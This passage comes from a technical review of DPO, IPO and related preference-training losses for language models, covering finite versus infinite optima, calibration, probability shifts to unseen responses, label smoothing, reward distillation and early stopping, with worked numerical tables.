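| Tang and colleagues, preference model as judge | Summaries | KL divergence, across many β values and checkpoints | Similar curves and peaks |
| Tang and colleagues, PaLM 2 as judge | Summaries | β chosen for each loss | Similar peaks |
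| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, 3B to 14B, several tasks | β and learning rate tuned for each loss | IPO similar to DPO or worse |

These results are consistent with each other if IPO mainly restrains the model more than DPO does at the same β. That restraint can help a developer who uses a default setting or trains for too long, but a well-tuned DPO run is not at a disadvantage. Over-optimisation weakened as the Pythia models grew, so the practical difference between the losses might be even smaller in the much larger models that leading laboratories train. These experiments don't test that, because all their models have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

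### Preference probabilities on held-out pairs

Win rates and KL divergence measure the consequences of a wide gap rather than the gap itself. Researchers could test the original criticism directly by training DPO and IPO on the same data, plotting the distributions of h and σ(βh) on held-out pairs, and comparing the implied preference with the share of people who prefer each response. No such comparison appears to exist for language models. The claim that DPO's preference probabilities are more extreme in practice therefore rests on the mathematics, the small problems and scattered training logs.

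Those logs usually contain averages, which can hide saturation. An average βh of 4 could mean that every pair has βh = 4, with an implied preference of 0.98, or that half the pairs have βh = 0 and half have βh = 8, with implied preferences of 0.5 and 0.9997. Distinguishing these cases requires the distribution of βh across pairs.

The test would need only one label per pair. Researchers could collect the held-out comparisons for which DPO implies a preference of about 0.98 and count how often the label matches the model's preference. If 80% of 1,000 such labels matched, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points, small enough to show clearly that the model is overconfident. Researchers would need repeated labels only to check individual pairs, for example whether the model gives a smaller gap to a pair that splits people 60 to 40 than to one on which nearly everyone agrees.

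A fair test would have to account for the different scales of the two losses. Suppose a DPO model and an IPO model each rank 75% of held-out pairs correctly. On every pair, the DPO model has a βh of 4 in favour of its preferred response, and the IPO model has a βh of 0.5, its target in the original form of the loss.

| | Implied preference | Share ranked correctly | Average log-sigmoid loss | Loss after the best rescaling |
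|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| IPO model | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The DPO and IPO models' outputs carry the same information, although the IPO model looks much better calibrated when measured directly. Multiplying βh by a constant, 0.27 for DPO and 2.2 for IPO, turns both implied preferences into the correct 0.75. Researchers should therefore fit one such constant for each method on separate data before comparing calibration. Any remaining difference would show which loss better distinguishes clear preferences from doubtful ones.

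Rescaling fixes the estimate of what people prefer but does not change the language model. If β is 0.1, the DPO model in this example has still raised the odds of its preferred response over the other by a factor of e^40, compared with e^5 for the IPO model. On the quarter of pairs that each model ranks wrongly, the same factors favour the response that people liked less. A complete test would therefore report both the gaps and the calibrated probabilities.

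Studies of calibration in language models often measure whether a model's confidence in a factual answer matches how often the answer is correct. Preference training may well affect this factual calibration too. But a model can be well calibrated on factual questions and still imply a preference of 0.98 where people split 60 to 40, because σ(βh) compares two complete responses under two models and does not estimate whether either is true.

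## What a fixed gap between two responses does not control

The gap h is the difference between two log-ratios, so neither DPO nor IPO constrains the total probability of the two responses. Suppose the reference model gives 0.3 to the chosen response, 0.3 to the rejected one and 0.4 to a third response that appears in no pair. All the policies in the table have a gap of 5, so at β = 0.1 each has an IPO loss of zero and a DPO loss of 0.474.

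| Chosen | Rejected | Third response | KL divergence from the reference | Implied probability that the third beats the chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.596 | 0.004 | 0.400 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.698 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.010 | 0.00007 | 0.990 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The last column applies DPO's preference formula to two responses that nobody compared. The policy in the bottom row would be correct if 61% of people preferred the third response to the chosen one, but the data contain no evidence about whether they do. A KL penalty would barely distinguish the first two policies, since they are almost equally far from the reference. Choosing between them requires an estimate of how good the third response is. In RLHF the reward model provides one, though it may be inaccurate for a response unlike those it was trained on.

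### Changes that leave both losses the same

Rafailov and colleagues put this argument in matrix form in their study of over-optimisation. The vector v has one entry for each possible response to each prompt, equal to the change in that response's log-probability since the start of training. Each preference pair is a row of the matrix Q, with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this row by v gives the gap h. The loss therefore depends on v only through Qv, so adding any vector u in the null space of Q, where Qu = 0, leaves the loss unchanged.

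The null space of Q is very large because Q has only 92,000 rows for the Reddit summary data, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 20-token responses to a single prompt.

Proposition 1 in the same paper gives conditions under which the loss has infinitely many minima that give probability to responses outside the data. Every prompt must have at least one response outside the data, and some direction in the null space must change only responses in the data. The proof moves along that direction until some response in the data has lost probability, then adjusts the responses outside the data until the probabilities again sum to 1. This adjustment does not change the loss because those responses have only zeros in Q.

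Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the proposition with conflicting labels. Each of two responses is preferred to the other once, and a third is never compared. Any policy that gives the first two equal probability minimises the DPO loss, whether each gets 0.5 or 0.001.

The null-space condition does not require conflict, however. Lowering the log-probability of every response in the data for a prompt by the same amount always leaves Qv unchanged, because each row of Q has one +1 and one −1. Conflict gives DPO a finite optimum. Without it, DPO has no minimum but IPO still does, so the proposition applies to IPO even on ordinary data with one label per pair.

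This shows what the losses permit, but training may never reach these policies because a language model cannot adjust each response separately. Rafailov and colleagues used a small tree to test which policies training does reach. The policy chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, much as a language model builds a response from tokens, which gives 27 possible sequences. They used a small recurrent network as the policy, trained it on three example sequences, and then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference pair made from two of those examples.

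All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the pair, often concentrating it on a few of them. Under IPO and SLiC, the probability of the sequences in the pair could fall sharply. One DPO run kept much of its probability on the chosen sequence, but repeated runs with the same settings divided the probability differently. The results were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Training on a single pair is an extreme case, and a real dataset constrains a network much more through its shared parameters. Still, the test shows that a finite target for h does not always prevent this shift.

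### How the chosen response can lose probability

Fisch and colleagues strengthen their result on infinite gaps under the same assumptions, that pairs share no responses and each response has its own parameter. They prove (Corollary 1) that a policy minimises the DPO loss, in the limit, exactly when the rejected responses have lost all their probability and every chosen response has kept some. A policy can therefore reach this limiting minimum while giving each chosen response a probability of only 10^(−30) and nearly all the rest to text outside the data.

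IPO's fixed gap keeps the rejected response from vanishing relative to the chosen one, but both can still become too rare to appear in practice. For example, at β = 0.1, with a reference that gives both responses equal probability, a chosen response at 10^(−30) and a rejected one at about 7 × 10^(−33) meet the target.

The earlier bag-of-words model, with one parameter per word, shows how training can reach such a policy. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 equally likely words and the two responses have 20 words each. They differ only in one word, which is "good" in the chosen response and "bad" in the other. Training raises the probability of "good" and lowers that of "bad". Raising "good" makes one word of the chosen response more likely, but it takes probability from the other 19.

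| Gap h | Change in log-probability of chosen | Change in log-probability of rejected | Probability of "good" repeated 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.3 | −2.7 | below 10^(−38) |
| 10 | +2.3 | −7.7 | about 10^(−18) |
| 20 | −52.7 | −72.7 | 0.41 |
| 30 | −146.9 | −176.9 | 0.99 |

The chosen response becomes more likely until h reaches about 8, then less likely, and past about 11.7 it is less likely than at the start. By h = 30 the model writes almost nothing but "good". Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which probability shifts towards whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response. They also show that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls throughout DPO training. Because the bound starts at 1, the probability itself can still rise for a while, as it does here.

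DPO and IPO move the parameters along the same line in this model, so the table applies to both. IPO at β = 0.1 stops at h = 5, when the chosen response is about ten times as likely as before. DPO at the same β passes h = 11.7 when its implicit preference probability is only 0.76, and it keeps increasing h. A fixed target can therefore protect the chosen response indirectly, by ending training before the damage begins. Whether it does depends on β and on the pair. With β = 0.02, the target is h = 25, well into the harmful range.

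Pairs of similar responses are the most vulnerable. If the two responses differ in ten words instead of one, each word's parameter has to move only a tenth as far to produce the same gap. With ten differing words and h = 20, the chosen response becomes about 18,000 times more likely than at the start. Fisch and colleagues conclude that early stopping has to compromise between similar and distinct pairs, because stopping when a similar pair starts to degenerate may leave a more distinct pair undertrained. Setting the same target h for every pair creates the same conflict.

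### When a fall in probability is expected

A fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before they apply DPO. If it has learned their distribution exactly, then the average over chosen responses of

log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π). Here the average runs over the reference model's responses, so this KL divergence is the reverse of the one in the RLHF penalty. A KL divergence is never negative, so the reference already gives these responses the highest average log-probability that any model could, and every change lowers it.

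Rafailov and colleagues used this relation to compare the fall in likelihood with the quality of the Pythia models' summaries. As the average log-ratio of held-out chosen responses became more negative, the win rate first rose and then declined, much as it did with the usual KL divergence. They conclude that some fall in likelihood is necessary for improvement under the standard procedure.

The word "necessary" describes the movement away from the reference better than it describes the fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability. A model has to change to improve, and when the reference matches the distribution of the chosen responses, any change lowers that average. If the chosen responses come from another model and the reference has not learned their distribution, the identity fails and the average can rise. The average also doesn't show where the probability went. A fall of 10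 could mean that the model now writes better answers than those in the data, or that it repeats one word.

More data does not always prevent a fall in probability either. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case in which DPO's exact optimum, even with unlimited labels, gives the best response less probability than the reference policy did. This happens because the policy has too few adjustable parameters.

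### Rewards that the model cannot represent

Their example has three responses, here called A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Under Bradley–Terry, 73% of people prefer A to C, 73% prefer B to A and 88% prefer B to C. The policy has one parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are in the ratio e^θ to e^(−θ) to 1, so it can raise the probability of A only by lowering that of B. The reference policy has θ = 0, which gives each response a probability of one third and an average reward of 1.

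If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, training raises A's probability to match the preference for A over C, while the best response, B, loses probability. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then lowers the average reward below the reference model's. IPO fails in the same way. The table gives the optimum of each loss at β = 1 when 90% of the comparisons are between A and C and each of the other two pairs makes up 5%.

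| | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| IPO | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.96 |

IPO does less harm here because it moves the policy less. At a β of about 0.24, it would move the policy as far as DPO does at β = 1 and lose as much reward. When h = 0, both losses push θ in proportion to q − ½ for each pair, where q is the share of people who prefer the first response, so they start to fail at the same point. Both raise B until comparisons between A and C exceed about 65% of the data, with the rest divided equally, and above that share they push θ in the wrong direction.

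RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this error. The reference policy incurs no KL penalty, so a policy with a lower average reward than the reference could not be the optimum. DPO instead fits the rewards that best predict the labels, among those its policy class can represent. Gopalan and colleagues show that this fit weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so collecting more comparisons of one pair can change which response the policy favours.

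A language model has billions of parameters but must assign probabilities to far more responses than that, so it may be able to fit every training pair and still be unable to represent the true reward of every response. The theory of Gopalan and colleagues uses a linear approximation near the reference that is accurate only at large β, so it does not predict how much reward a typical run loses.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable term to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty pushes these terms towards the part of the reward that would not affect the best policy near the reference. The terms can then account for reward that the policy cannot represent.

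The researchers trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions with ten possible answers each. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6%, IPO 47.2% and AuxDPO 52.0%. On Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, also trained on MMLU-Pro, DPO improved the ranking of right over wrong answers more than IPO did. These results support AuxDPO more clearly than either of the older losses. In their ablations the researchers used the same optimisation settings for every method, so any difference between DPO and IPO there may partly reflect how each loss responds to those settings.

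### When the reference favours the rejected response

As in the earlier two-action example, a finite target can be too small to reverse the reference model's preference. Suppose the reference model's log-odds of chosen against rejected are −20, so the rejected response is about 500 million times as likely as the chosen one. With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, so training stops at log-odds of −15, where the rejected response is still 3.3 million times as likely. DPO keeps widening the gap, and once h passes 20, the chosen response becomes more likely.

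This is the best argument for an open-ended loss. IPO could correct the pair with a β below 0.025, but that would also set a target above 20 for every other pair, including those the reference already ranks correctly.

When the reference model strongly prefers the rejected response, DPO corrects the ranking only after the loss on that pair is already small. According to a theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when the pair's DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected response. With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.127 for c = 20 and 0.0067 for c = 50. A single pair following the growth equation derived earlier takes 18 times as long to reach the second threshold as the first.

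The correction also depends on treating one label as proof that everyone agrees. If β = 0.1 and the reference log-odds are −20, DPO's optimum reverses the ranking only when more than 88% of people prefer the chosen response. If 80% prefer it and the data record that share, the optimal gap is 13.9, which raises the log-odds to −6.1 and leaves the pair misranked. With a single label, DPO eventually reverses the ranking in every case, even when the label came from a dissenting minority and the reference had the ranking right.

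To see how often DPO corrects rankings, the researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data and tracked 1,000 training pairs over five passes. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the fall in training loss came from wider gaps on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise. A developer who stops at the lowest validation loss therefore gets few corrected rankings, even though DPO's loss keeps pushing the gaps wider.

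Finished models show the same shortfall. Zephyr 7B, trained with DPO, gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs from a validation set with several ratings per pair. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length, which removes the penalty on longer responses, raised this to 54%. The theoretical optimum would have ranked nearly all the pairs correctly at most values of β.

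Correcting more rankings would not necessarily improve a model's answers. During DPO training of the Pythia model, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first, but as the weights moved further from the reference, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The researchers suggest that widening the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. A ranking is also a poor guide to what a model writes when the model would almost never produce either response.

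### Repeated rounds

Developers sometimes run preference training in rounds, making each round's model the reference for the next. The gaps then add up, as they do when TRL updates the reference during training. If every round reaches the optimum of IPO's objective, the policy changes from π_t to

π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y) · exp(g_t(y)/β) / Z,

where g_t(y) is the average win rate of y against the responses sampled in that round.

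If the sampling distribution and the preferences stay the same, so does g, and each round adds the same amount to a given gap as the round before. Ten rounds at β = 1 then give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. With enough rounds, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest average win rate.

The model can therefore end up giving nearly all the probability to a response that only a small majority prefers. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses in every round, IPO at β = 0.1 adds 1 to the gap each time, and after ten rounds the odds of the preferred response have grown 22,000-fold. DPO's gap also grows each round when repeated labels give it a finite optimum, but by 4.1 instead of 1.

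Circular preferences can produce cycles instead, if each round samples its responses from the current model. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. As A becomes common, C wins more of its comparisons and gains probability. B then gains in the same way, and later A does again. These swings grow over time. Starting from probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at β = 0.1, the formula gives C about 94% after 8 rounds, B about 97% after 11 and A about 94% after 15.

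The swings grow because the product of the three probabilities shrinks every round. The win rates always sum to 3/2, and their average under the current policy is always one half. By Jensen's inequality, the factor Z therefore exceeds e^(1/(2β)) unless all three win rates are equal, which makes the product smaller. A larger β slows the growth but doesn't stop it. At β = 1, a small departure from equal probabilities grows by about 1.5% a round.

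Keeping the original model as the reference while sampling from the latest one prevents the gaps from accumulating. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no gap in IPO's optimal policy can then exceed 1/β, however many rounds are run. In the circular example with a uniform reference, small departures from equal probabilities shrink to zero if β is above about 0.17. Below that value they grow, and the model's most probable response can keep changing from round to round even though every gap stays bounded.

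## Other ways to give the loss a finite optimum

IPO replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared loss and gives the gap a finite target. Several other methods make only one of these changes, or choose the target differently, which helps to separate the effects of the two changes.

### Label smoothing

The smallest change keeps the log-sigmoid and softens the 0/1 labels. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as wrong with probability ε. In the form given in *DARC* (2026), with ε between 0 and ½ and z standing for βh, the loss for one pair is

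−(1 − ε) · log σ(z) − ε · log σ(−z).

This is the earlier loss for repeated labels with 1 − ε in place of the share q, so the minimum lies at

βh = log((1 − ε)/ε).

For ε = 0.1 the optimum is 2.2, so a finite optimum does not require a squared loss.

| ε | Optimal βh | Optimal h at β = 0.1 | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46.0 | about 9 × 10^19 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29.4 | about 6 × 10^12 |
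| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 | about 3.5 billion-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 | about 1 million-fold |
| 0.378 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 148-fold |

The last row, label smoothing with ε = 0.378, has the same optimum as IPO at every β for a pair considered alone. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise, while *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise of 20% to 40%. IPO's target therefore corresponds to a noise rate near the top of the higher range. With ε in the lower range, the optimum is finite, but the odds can still become very large.

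The two losses treat easy pairs differently. Above the optimum, the slope of the smoothed loss in z never exceeds ε, whereas IPO's slope keeps growing. In the earlier example with gaps of 10a, b, b and a − b, IPO misranked the fourth pair at every β. Label smoothing also misranks it at ε = 0.1, but its optimum ranks all four pairs correctly when ε is below about 0.045. At ε = 0.01, the optimal values of βh are about 48, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.1. The first value, however, is more than ten times the 4.6 it would be if that pair were trained alone.

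Random labelling errors do not by themselves give the loss a finite optimum. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) gives the exact probability of the observed label as (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z) when labels flip with probability ε. As z grows, the negative logarithm of this probability falls towards −log(1 − ε), about 0.105 for ε = 0.1, but does not reach it at any finite z. Conservative DPO averages the logarithms of σ(z) and σ(−z), with the same weights, instead of taking the logarithm of their average. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the exact loss and, unlike the exact loss, has its minimum at a finite z.

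Robust DPO, another method for noisy labels, subtracts the flipped-label term where conservative DPO adds it:

[−(1 − ε) · log σ(z) + ε · log σ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).

For a single label, the slope of the robust DPO loss tends to −ε/(1 − 2ε) as βh grows, or −0.125 at ε = 0.1, so the loss keeps falling without limit. The subtraction is meant to recover the average loss that clean labels would have given, not to bound the loss. If 80% of many labels favour one response and ε is 0.1, the optimal βh is 1.95 under robust DPO, 1.39 under DPO and 1.05 under label smoothing.

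Papers use the name "robust DPO" for different formulas. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, use it for the smoothed formula, while Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use it for the one with the subtraction. If Sun and colleagues ran their experiments with the formula they print, their results are a small test of label smoothing. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B had a win rate of 43.7% with that loss, 42.7% with DPO and 35.9% with IPO. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 20.9%, 20.2% and 19.3%. With standard errors of 1.2 to 1.5 points, neither model shows a clear difference between smoothing and plain DPO.

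### Soft labels from several annotators

Label smoothing applies the same ε to every pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes conservative DPO with a separate soft label p̂ for each pair. If p̂ is the share of annotators who chose a response, the loss is the same as for repeated labels, and the optimum is still at infinity when annotators are unanimous.

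One remedy is to add an imaginary vote for each side before computing the share. A single label then gives a share of 2/3, and the optimum is the log-odds of that share, 0.69. Five unanimous labels give an optimum of 1.79 and twenty give 3.04, so the optimum rises as more labels agree. IPO with soft labels has a finite target without the imaginary votes, but that target is then the same for one label as for twenty unanimous ones.

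### Reward distillation

Fisch and colleagues keep the square and take the target from a trained reward model. For any two responses y_1 and y_2, with h measured from the first to the second, their distillation loss is

(βh − [r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)])².

As in RLHF, the optimal gap is the reward difference divided by β, so each pair has its own target. The version of IPO with its target at βh = 1 is the special case where the winner's reward is 1 and the loser's is 0.

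The loss needs scores but no labels, so developers can add unlabelled pairs and score them once, before training. Fisch and colleagues prove, without assuming Bradley–Terry, that if the pairs cover every prompt and response and the rewards are finite, the minimiser also maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence. Real datasets cover far less than that, so probability can still move to unseen responses.

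A reward model also produces targets that are consistent with one another. It gives each response one score, so in the earlier example, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the difference between A and C equals the sum of the other two differences, and the policy can match all three. Under IPO with β = 0.1, the gap between A and C is 10 without the direct comparison between them and 6.7 with it, so further evidence for A narrows its lead. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 has the same flaw, since the direct comparison reduces βh between A and C from 4.4 to 3.3.

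Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on Reddit summaries, using deliberately biased training data. They first trained an "oracle" reward model and relabelled every pair with it, so that they could judge the results by the same standard as the labels. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points. All policies started from the same fine-tuned PaLM 2 model and trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about five passes through the data. They tuned β separately for each method.

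When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method earned a higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). Distillation from an ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different length preferences, generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best and again significantly outperformed DPO and IPO. Fisch and colleagues do not claim a significant advantage at 60%, the setting closest to the oracle's own preference.

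The methods also nearly tied on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, DPO won 64.2% of comparisons against the starting model, single-model distillation won 65.6% and the ensemble won 65.8%. When compared directly, DPO and single-model distillation each won 48.2% of the time, and the ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%. This test did not include IPO.

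IPO and distillation both use a squared loss, so distillation's advantage on biased data most likely comes from its targets. The single reward model was trained on the same biased labels as the policies, so its benefit came from how it generalised across pairs. The ensemble had a further advantage because its designers knew that length was the source of the bias and deliberately varied it.

The experiment also included a variant with a finite optimum but no reward model. It adds a penalty of γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the DPO loss. For one pair, with the chosen response's probability held fixed and the penalty estimated from the pair itself, Fisch and colleagues derive an optimal gap of

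h = log(α − 1)/β, where γ = β/α.

This equals label smoothing with ε = 1/α. The variant did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that a finite optimum alone helps little with biased data. But the penalty was weak. At β = 1, its largest value in the experiment corresponds to an ε of only 0.01.

### Anchoring each response

The losses based only on the gap let both responses in a pair lose probability together. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add a target for each one. With u for the chosen response's log-ratio, log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)], and v for the rejected one's, so that h = u − v, their loss is

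−log σ(u − v) + (u − 1/(2β))² + (v + 1/(2β))².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives h = 1/β + σ(−h), with u and v equally far from zero. At β = 0.1 the optimal gap exceeds 10 by less than 0.0001, and at β = 1 it is 1.23. When β is small, the squared terms therefore determine the optimum almost entirely, and the gap is twice IPO's.

At β = 0.1, Cal-DPO's anchors make the chosen response 148 times as likely as before and the rejected one 1/148 as likely. These targets cannot hold for all responses. Suppose half of what the reference model writes is good, with reward ½, and half is bad, with reward −½. The optimal policy for these rewards includes a normalising term, log Z, which the anchors leave out. Here log Z is 4.3, and subtracting it from the anchors gives u = 0.69 and v = −9.3. Good responses therefore only double in probability, since together they already had half. A model can still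 meet the anchors on a finite training set, but the extra probability has to come from other responses, including good ones.

Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B on UltraFeedback for the first two tests below, and Pythia 2.8B on each task's own data for the last two. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. The last two columns give win rates against the datasets' chosen responses, judged by GPT-4.

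| | GSM8K | IFEval | Reddit summaries | Helpful and Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 | 3.2 | – | – |
| DPO | 21.8 | 10.5 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 11.5 | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| SLiC | 33.7 | 12.5 | 55.7 | 57.7 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 13.3 | 58.9 | 63.4 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 21.7 | 59.4 | 64.6 |

CPO combines a pairwise loss with a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response. It comes close to Cal-DPO on every benchmark except IFEval, so much of Cal-DPO's gain may come from keeping the chosen response likely. The mathematics results are inconclusive, because SLiC, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a purely pairwise hinge loss, did as well as CPO on them.

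They also added the anchors to IPO, whose gap was already finite, and reported better results on the Helpful and Harmless data. This is the most direct evidence that anchoring helps beyond bounding the gap, but the anchors also raise IPO's optimal gap at β = 0.1 from 5 to 6.7, so the comparison doesn't isolate that additional benefit.

### Margins and weights that differ by pair

IPO uses the same target for every pair, however strongly people prefer one response to the other. Three recent methods adjust the loss for each pair or prompt but keep the log-sigmoid. Rho multiplies the DPO loss by a weight w from a separate reward model. Sun and colleagues subtract a margin γ from βh. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) subtracts a margin m based on how strongly the annotator preferred the response, then divides by a scale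 q that a small network learns for each prompt.

None of these changes makes the optimum finite for a pair with one label. The table applies the earlier growth calculation, treating w, γ, m and q as constants and measuring time t in units of 1/(cβ²).

| Method | Loss for one pair | βh late in training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | log t |
| Rho | −w · log σ(βh) | log t + log w |
| Sun and colleagues | −log σ(βh − γ) | log t + γ |
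| Khorasani and colleagues, margin inside the scale | −log σ((βh − m)/q) | q · log(t/q²) + m |
| Khorasani and colleagues, margin outside the scale | −log σ(βh/q − m) | q · [log(t/q²) + m] |

Rho states a finite target, βh = c · d, where d is the true reward difference and c is above 1 for unclear pairs and below 1 for clear ones. The target holds only if the data contain labels in both directions, in the proportions that Bradley–Terry predicts. With d = 0.5 and c = 4, the target is 2, which implies a preference probability of 88% when only 62% of people prefer that response. On clear pairs, Rho keeps training stable by giving a weight of 1 to labels that contradict the reward model, which removes most of the intended damping. For a clear pair with d = 8 and c = ½, the weights put the optimum at 7.98 instead of 4.

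Rho trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Reddit summaries, trying β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for each method. Rho's method beat IPO by 65 to 68 percentage points (wins minus losses), DPO by 31 to 35, and β-DPO, which adapts β to each batch, by 2 to 11. Most of the gain came from the larger weights on unclear pairs. Those weights alone gave a net win rate of 80% to 83% over the starting model, compared with 48% to 52% for the damping alone and 42% to 45% for DPO.

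Afzali and colleagues weight each pair by a small annotator model's confidence in its label, and apply the weights to both DPO and IPO. For a single pair, the weighting leaves IPO's target at 1/(2β) and DPO's at infinity. When pairs share parameters, those labeled with higher confidence have more influence on the fitted parameters.

Sun and colleagues recompute their margins during training, giving larger ones to pairs whose gaps are already wide. They describe this as a form of adaptive label smoothing, which they derive by equating the values of the smoothed and margin-shifted losses at a given gap. The two losses still have different minima, because only the smoothed loss rises again at large gaps. Most of their reported gains come from adding the margins to SimPO, a method that uses log-probabilities per token and no reference model. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the margins raised SimPO's length-controlled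 win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%.

Khorasani and colleagues use a large q to represent a prompt with noisy preferences. With no margin, a prompt with q = 2 has a narrower gap than one with q = ½ until t is about 9, and a wider gap after that. By t = 10,000, βh is 15.6 for the noisy prompt and 5.3 for the clear one. A larger q weakens the initial gradient but also delays saturation, so long training separates the responses most on the prompts with the noisiest labels.

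Their best-performing version also divides each log-ratio by the response's length. When used to train Llama 3.1 8B, it beat DPO in 68% of comparisons on a set of 400 prompts and 65% on a set of 800, with a reward model as the judge. These figures measure the combined effect of margins, scales and length normalisation.

### Early stopping

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and limit the gap by stopping training early. Under the single-pair growth equation, βh reaches 2.2, the optimum of label smoothing with ε = 0.1, after about 10 units of time. Unlike a finite optimum, the value of βh when training stops depends on the learning rate. Doubling the rate for the same number of gradient-descent steps raises βh to 2.9. At β = 0.1, this increase multiplies the odds by a further 1,300.

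Stopping training at the same time for all pairs also leaves them with different gaps. If one pair's gap responds twenty times as strongly to each update as another's, like the pair with twenty word swaps in the earlier bag-of-words example, it reaches βh = 5.3 by the time the slower pair reaches 2.2. Label smoothing would eventually bring both to 2.2 if the model could adjust them separately.

Stopping at the lowest validation loss makes the choice of stopping point less arbitrary. If a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly and all its gaps have the same size h, the held-out loss is lowest at βh = log 3, or about 1.1. Label smoothing with ε = 0.25 has the same optimum. Held-out errors thus substitute for the annotator disagreement that a single label per pair omits, but only as an average over the whole dataset.

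The order of the data matters too. In the Pythia experiments described earlier, weakly regularised runs typically did best after a quarter of their 92,000 pairs. Stopping there leaves out the other 69,000, and the shuffle determines which pairs those are. Even in a full pass, if the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a pair nine tenths of the way through is trained on at a tenth of the initial rate.
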